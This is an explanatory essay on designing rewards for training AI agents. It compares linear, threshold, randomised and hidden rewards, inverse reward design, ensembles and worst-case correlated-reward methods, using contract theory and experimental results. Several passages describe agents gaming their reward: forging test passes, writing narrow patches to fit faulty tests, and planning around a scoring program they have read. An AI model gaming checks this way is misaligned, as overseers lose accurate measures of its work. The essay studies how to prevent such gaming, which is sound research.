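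A theorem in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* is harder to reconcile with the case for linear rewards. It assumes that the designer knows the true value of every response, that the policy is the best one under a KL penalty, and that the reward must lie between 0 and some maximum, B. Under these assumptions, the best reward is B for every response worth more than a threshold and 0 for every response worth less. The threshold is the average value that the resulting policy achieves. Making a response more likely raises the average if the response is better than average and lowers it otherwise, so the designer should give above-average responses the highest reward allowed and below-average responses the lowest.

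This result depends on the limit on the reward. The table shows an original calculation for three responses, worth 0, 8 and 10, which the reference policy gives with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The KL penalty has a strength of 1.

| Reward | Average value | KL distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, from 0 to 2 | 7.22 | 0.27 |
| Threshold, 0 or 2 | 7.40 | 0.33 |
| Linear, from 0 to 2.27 | 7.47 | 0.33 |

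Whether a threshold or a linear reward does better depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. The threshold does better when both rewards have the same range, and the linear reward does better when both move the policy the same distance. The second result holds in general, because of all policies at a given KL distance from the starting policy, the one with the highest average value comes from a reward linear in value.

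The paper's opening example shows how easily an effect of a reward's scale can be mistaken for an effect of its shape. A model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. Using these values as rewards raises neutral answers to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise them to 69%. Both rewards are linear in value, as any reward is when there are only two answers, but the second is three times as steep.

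The paper's experiments use the reward to steer an already trained model's choice of words as it writes. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average scores on one set of questions under two steering methods, ARGS and controlled decoding. Without steering, the average was 2.95.

| Reward | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score unchanged | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Soft threshold at the average score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
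| Soft threshold at the calculated optimum | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The researchers chose a steering strength that suited the unchanged score and used it for every method, which is fairer to the linear reward than most comparisons. But the scores come from the same reward model that did the steering, so they measure m. GPT-4 rated the responses from the soft threshold as good as or better than those from the unchanged score about 67% of the time. The researchers suggest using their method in GRPO training too, but leave testing this to future work.

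## Do random, hidden or cautious rewards resist gaming better?

Carroll proved that no single contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. But Kambhampati proved that choosing at random between two linear contracts guarantees more than the best single contract whenever that contract pays the agent a share above zero.

### A coin toss between two shares

In the earlier example, the known work produces 50 or 150 with equal chance and costs the agent 25. The best fixed contract is a half share, which guarantees the principal 25. The worst case under this contract is that the agent takes a free action that produces 50.

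Suppose she tosses a coin instead, and offers a half share on heads and 30% on tails. At 30%, known work earns the agent only 5 after costs, so the agent would switch to a free action that produces about 17. If she always offered 30%, that switch would leave her with less than 12. With the coin toss, an agent whose only free action is this one still does the known work on heads, and she averages about 31. An agent that also has the free action producing 50 prefers that one at either share, so she keeps 25 on heads and 35 on tails, or 30 on average. Her guarantee is therefore the lower average, 30.

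The toss helps only if the agent's unknown actions exist before it and don't depend on it, and the agent sees the result before choosing what to do. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, point out that hiding the result from an agent that doesn't mind risk amounts to offering the average contract. Here the average is a 40% share, which guarantees 22.5, less than the fixed half share does.

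The gain from randomising also disappears if the unknown actions can adapt to the draw, because the principal then faces the worst case for whichever share is drawn. This may better describe a worker who looks for shortcuts after learning her rate. Kambhampati accepts that the case for randomising depends on whether the principal believes the unknown actions are determined before or after the draw.

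### The best lottery is still linear

Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, and a group that included Kambhampati independently worked out the best lottery over contracts, then merged their papers. They found that a principal can replace each contract in a lottery, whatever their shape, with a suitable linear one at the same odds without lowering her guarantee.

The proof extends Carroll's. For each contract in the lottery, an imaginary adversary picks the action it wants the agent to take. Every action it adds is also available under the other contracts, so it must ensure that the agent prefers the intended action under each one. These conditions link the contracts, but Kambhampati and colleagues show that the links that matter need not form a loop. They can then make the contracts linear one at a time, as Carroll's proof does with a single contract.

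The best lottery draws from every share between zero and a ceiling, and larger shares are more likely, in proportion to 1/(1 − α). Its guarantee is

the largest value of U(α)/(−ln(1 − α)),

where U(α) is the most the agent can earn from known actions at a share of α. In the example U(α) is 100α − 25, which puts the ceiling at about 61.8% and the guarantee at about 38.2.

Raising the agent's share by one percentage point gives it another 1% of the output it is producing. Adding up these gains from a share of zero to the ceiling gives the agent's payoff at the ceiling, which is at least the 36.8 it could earn from known work. When the agent's share is α, the principal keeps 1 − α of output, but she draws that share with a probability proportional to 1/(1 − α), so the two factors cancel. Her average payoff is then at least 36.8/0.96 = 38.2, where 0.96 is −ln(1 − 0.618).

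In the worst case, an agent with the top share produces 100 and one with almost no share produces about 38. The principal keeps 38.2 either way, so she has no reason to go back on the draw once she sees it. Kambhampati and colleagues also show that offering the agent a menu cannot raise the guarantee further.

If the known work cost 81 instead of 25, the best fixed share would guarantee 1 and the best lottery about 4.7. As the cost approaches the value of the output, the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the fixed share's grows without limit, but both guarantees shrink towards zero.

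Randomising adds nothing without limited liability, when a fixed fee already secures 75, or under Rosenthal's conditions for a plain linear reward.

### What a lottery does in training

The lottery's advantage does not carry over to training. This follows from combining these results with the earlier point that a designer gives up nothing by giving reward. In the coin-toss example, worst-case output is 50 with or without the toss. The principal gains only because she sometimes pays less for that output, and a designer would not benefit from that saving.

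A trained agent usually can't see which reward rate was drawn. If the designer rewards each passed test with either 0.05 or 0.15, chosen at random after the attempt, training responds to the average of 0.1. An average of linear rewards is also linear, so the result is the ordinary linear reward with added noise. If the designer draws one rate for a whole group of attempts, GRPO cancels the rate out.

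Randomness helps more when the reward depends on a threshold and the agent can't see the pass mark. Suppose the designer picks a pass mark from 1 to 10 at random for each attempt, with each number equally likely, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent passes at least that many tests. An attempt that passes seven tests meets the mark seven times out of ten, so its average reward is 0.7. On average, then, the agent earns 0.1 per test passed. In the ten-fault example, the careful method now beats the reckless rewrite, as long as the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by their spread. An agent that could read the pass mark in advance would face an ordinary threshold again, and one that forged passes on all ten tests would meet any pass mark.

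### Choosing at random what to check

Randomness is more useful for deciding which qualities to check. In the earlier example with 100 units of effort, an agent rewarded only for correctness neglects maintainability, and the total value is 10. Suppose the designer can check only one quality per attempt. If she tosses a coin after each attempt to decide which one, the two qualities count equally in the average reward. The agent then divides its effort evenly, and the total rises to 14.1 with the same number of checks. If the agent knew the result of the toss beforehand, it would put all its effort into the quality she was about to check, and the total would be 10 again.

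The random draw changes what the reward covers but keeps the reward linear. It also lets a designer use checks that are too expensive to make every time. If an expert reviews one attempt in ten, chosen at random, and each review counts ten times, the average reward is the same as if the expert reviewed them all, though training becomes noisier. Random checking doesn't help with qualities that nobody can check.

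*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. The paper also quotes Bevan and Hood, who recommended more randomness in assessing English hospitals and compared it to an unseen examination.

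### Hiding the weights

A public linear formula can also encourage gaming. According to Ederer and colleagues, *U.S. News* ranked American law schools by a weighted sum of reputation (40%), selectivity (25%), graduates' jobs (20%) and faculty resources (15%). Law schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised their median test scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

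Ederer and colleagues ask when a principal should keep such weights secret. Their agent is averse to risk and works on two tasks, and only the agent knows which task is easier for it. The principal wants a reasonable amount of work on both. Ederer and colleagues prove that if the agent knows the linear rates, the principal can't get both possible types of agent to work on both tasks, even if she offers a menu of rates.

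Her alternative is to write two linear schemes, each favouring a different task, and pick one by a fair coin flip. The agent can't see the result before it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has ten hours and that each hour on task A costs it 0.2 less than an hour on task B. If both tasks pay 2 an hour, it spends all ten hours on A. If the coin flip instead decides which task pays 3 an hour and which pays 1, ten hours on A would earn either 30 or 10, while five hours on each would earn exactly 20. An agent that dislikes risk enough to subtract 0.01 times the variance of its pay when it values an option would spend 7.5 hours on A and 2.5 on B. With rates of 4 and 0, it would spend about 5.6 and 4.4, because a bigger gap between the rates gives it a stronger reason to hedge.

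The disadvantage is that the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk. For any hidden scheme of this kind, some known scheme produces the same total effort with less risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that known rates are better if the worker has no private information, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance between them enough.

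Hidden rates do better than equal rates if the agent only slightly prefers one task, or if it is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise. They also do better if the errors in the two measures are small or tend to move together. Equal rates let these errors partly offset each other, and unequal rates lose most of this benefit, but in these cases the loss is unimportant. Ederer and colleagues prove these results for extreme cases, such as a very slight preference, and use numerical examples to show that the same factors matter between these extremes.

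A trained agent generally fails the condition about risk, because standard training maximises average reward. If the reward rates for the two tasks were 3 and 1 in random order, the agent would act as if each rate were 2 and put all its effort into the easier task. The designer could make the agent averse to risk by having the reward rise more slowly as the total score grows. But if she measures both tasks anyway, she can reward balance directly, for example by basing the reward on the lower of the two scores.

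Keeping fixed weights secret helps even less in training, because the updates reinforce whatever the formula rewards, whether or not the agent knows the formula. Secrecy can still stop an agent from reading the scoring program and planning around it, as hiding the tests did in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer who uses a lottery over rewards still treats the measure as correct. If she suspects that it is wrong, she can instead have the agent consider several goals she might have meant.

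*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is an early version of this idea. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a method for inferring the designer's real objective from the reward she wrote and the setting she wrote it for. Suppose she wrote a reward for passing tests while looking only at programs with accurate tests. On those programs, "pass the tests" and "follow the specification" rank every attempt identically, so her choice of reward is equally good evidence for either objective.

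When one test in five contradicts the specification, the test score and the specification score can favor different programs. A program that follows the specification scores 0.8 on the tests and 1 on the specification. A program altered to satisfy the faulty test scores 1 on the tests but might score 0 on the specification. An agent that judges each program by its lower score chooses the one that follows the specification. This works only if the written reward was right in its original setting and the designer's real objective is among the candidate objectives.

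### Asking several reward models

With an ensemble, the designer trains several reward models and combines their scores, hoping that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each give a good reply a 6. Four of them give a padded reply a 5, but the fifth overrates padding and gives it a 14. The padded reply wins by 6.8 to 6 if the designer averages the scores, but loses by 5 to 6 if the designer uses the lowest score. If all five models overrate padding, neither averaging nor using the lowest score helps.

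Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble of five small reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They averaged the models' scores and judged the results with a much larger reward model. The score rose from 15.97 to 16.12, while two methods that used a single small reward model reached 16.32 and 16.51. This is weak evidence against ensembles in general, because averaging is the less cautious way to combine scores and because models trained on the same data may well share their mistakes.

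### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues' own method assumes that the measure and the true reward have a known correlation, r, across the behaviour of a reference policy. It then trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation, so it doesn't need a list of candidate rewards.

The calculation is easiest after rescaling both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward must then equal

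r × measure + √(1 − r²) × z,

where z is anything with the same average and variance that is uncorrelated with the measure. The designer knows nothing else about z, so she assumes the worst.

How much harm z can do depends on how far the agent's behaviour has moved. For each behaviour, take its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the reference policy. The variance of that ratio is called χ². If P is the new policy's average score on the measure, then P² is the part of the movement that the measure accounts for, and z can exploit the rest. The worst possible average true reward is therefore

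r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²),

and the method trains the agent to make this as large as possible.

In the earlier example with three kinds of attempt, a strong reward for passed tests led the agent to write narrow patches. The worst-case method ranks careful work higher. With an r of 0.8, the worst case for a policy that always works carefully is 0.63 standard deviations above the reference policy's average, while the worst case for one that always writes narrow patches is 4.6 standard deviations below it.

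If the reference policy never takes an action, the correlation puts no limit on how bad that action could be. The agent should therefore avoid all new behaviour, good or bad. But Carroll's principal can welcome an unknown action because she will see what it actually produces.

### Does the method work?

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues. ORPO rewards the agent for scoring well on the measure and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The table shows average true rewards in five simulated tasks, where higher is better. For the language model, the "true" reward is the larger reward model's score, which is also only a measure of quality.

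| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case method | Its linear version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Blood glucose, in thousands | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | Not tested |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | Not tested |

ORPO did better than the basic worst-case method in three of the five tasks. But in the pandemic task, where the measure omitted the political cost of restrictions, it made the agent worse than the reference policy it started from. The worst-case method improved on the reference policy in every task, so it seems to give up some average performance for protection against the worst outcomes. The comparison favored ORPO, because its settings were chosen to give the best true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally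 know.

However, the worst-case calculation may explain little of the pandemic result. Both methods train a second network to estimate how far the agent has moved. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly and left the rest of ORPO unchanged, ORPO's score rose from −12.8 to −11.1, almost as high as the new method's.

Liu and colleagues emphasise the worst-case scores, on which their method usually leads by a wide margin. In the traffic task it scored −268, against −19,600 for ORPO. But their method trains the agent to maximise this score, and the reference policy scores exactly 0 because it involves no change in behaviour. The basic method scored below 0 in all five tasks, so training didn't find the best policy by the method's own standard. The worst-case scores therefore didn't guarantee any improvement over the reference policy, although the true rewards did improve.

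The linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown weights that can't be negative. This rules out many implausible rewards. Liu and colleagues tried it on two tasks, and its worst-case scores were 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they let the worst-case reward use the true reward's features, including some that the measure left out, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Omitted features are therefore a problem for this method, as they are for an ordinary linear reward.

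The designer also has to choose r, usually without knowing its correct value. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. A poor choice can make the worst case much worse. In the traffic task, an agent trained with an r of 0.9 had a worst-case score of about −9,300 even when 0.9 was the correct value, while one trained with 0.3 scored −22. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

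### What the more complex schemes require

| Scheme | What has to be true of the measure | What the designer has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear reward | The agent can't raise it without raising output | One measure and a rate |
| Random checks | Each check is accurate when she makes it | A way to check every quality that matters |
| Inverse reward design | It was right in the setting she wrote it for | That setting and a range of possible objectives |
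| Ensemble | The models make different mistakes | Several reward models |
| Worst correlated reward | Its correlation with true value is known | A reference policy and the correlation |

Computing a linear reward takes one multiplication once the designer has the measure. An ensemble of five models has to score every attempt five times. Liu and colleagues' method took about 10 hours to train in the traffic task, compared with 5 for standard ORPO. In the glucose task, it took 37 hours, compared with 7. Most of the extra time went to the network that estimates how far the agent has moved. The linear version also needs a calculation whose running time grows with the cube of the number of features.

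The schemes differ just as much in how easily an auditor can check them. Anyone who has the test results can recompute a reward of 0.1 per passed test. With random checks, an auditor also needs a record of the draws. An auditor can see where an ensemble's models disagree, but not why. In Liu and colleagues' basic method, the worst-case reward changes whenever the policy does, so an auditor has no fixed formula to examine.

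Their linear version produces a weight for each feature, and they recommend using these weights to find weak points in the measure. But the weights are hard to interpret. In the traffic task, acceleration had the largest weight for most of training, while the weight on the distance between cars fell almost to zero. In the final evaluation, distance had the largest weight and acceleration the smallest. A difference in feature scaling might explain the reversal, but a designer using these weights to repair her measure could start with a different feature depending on which set she looked at.
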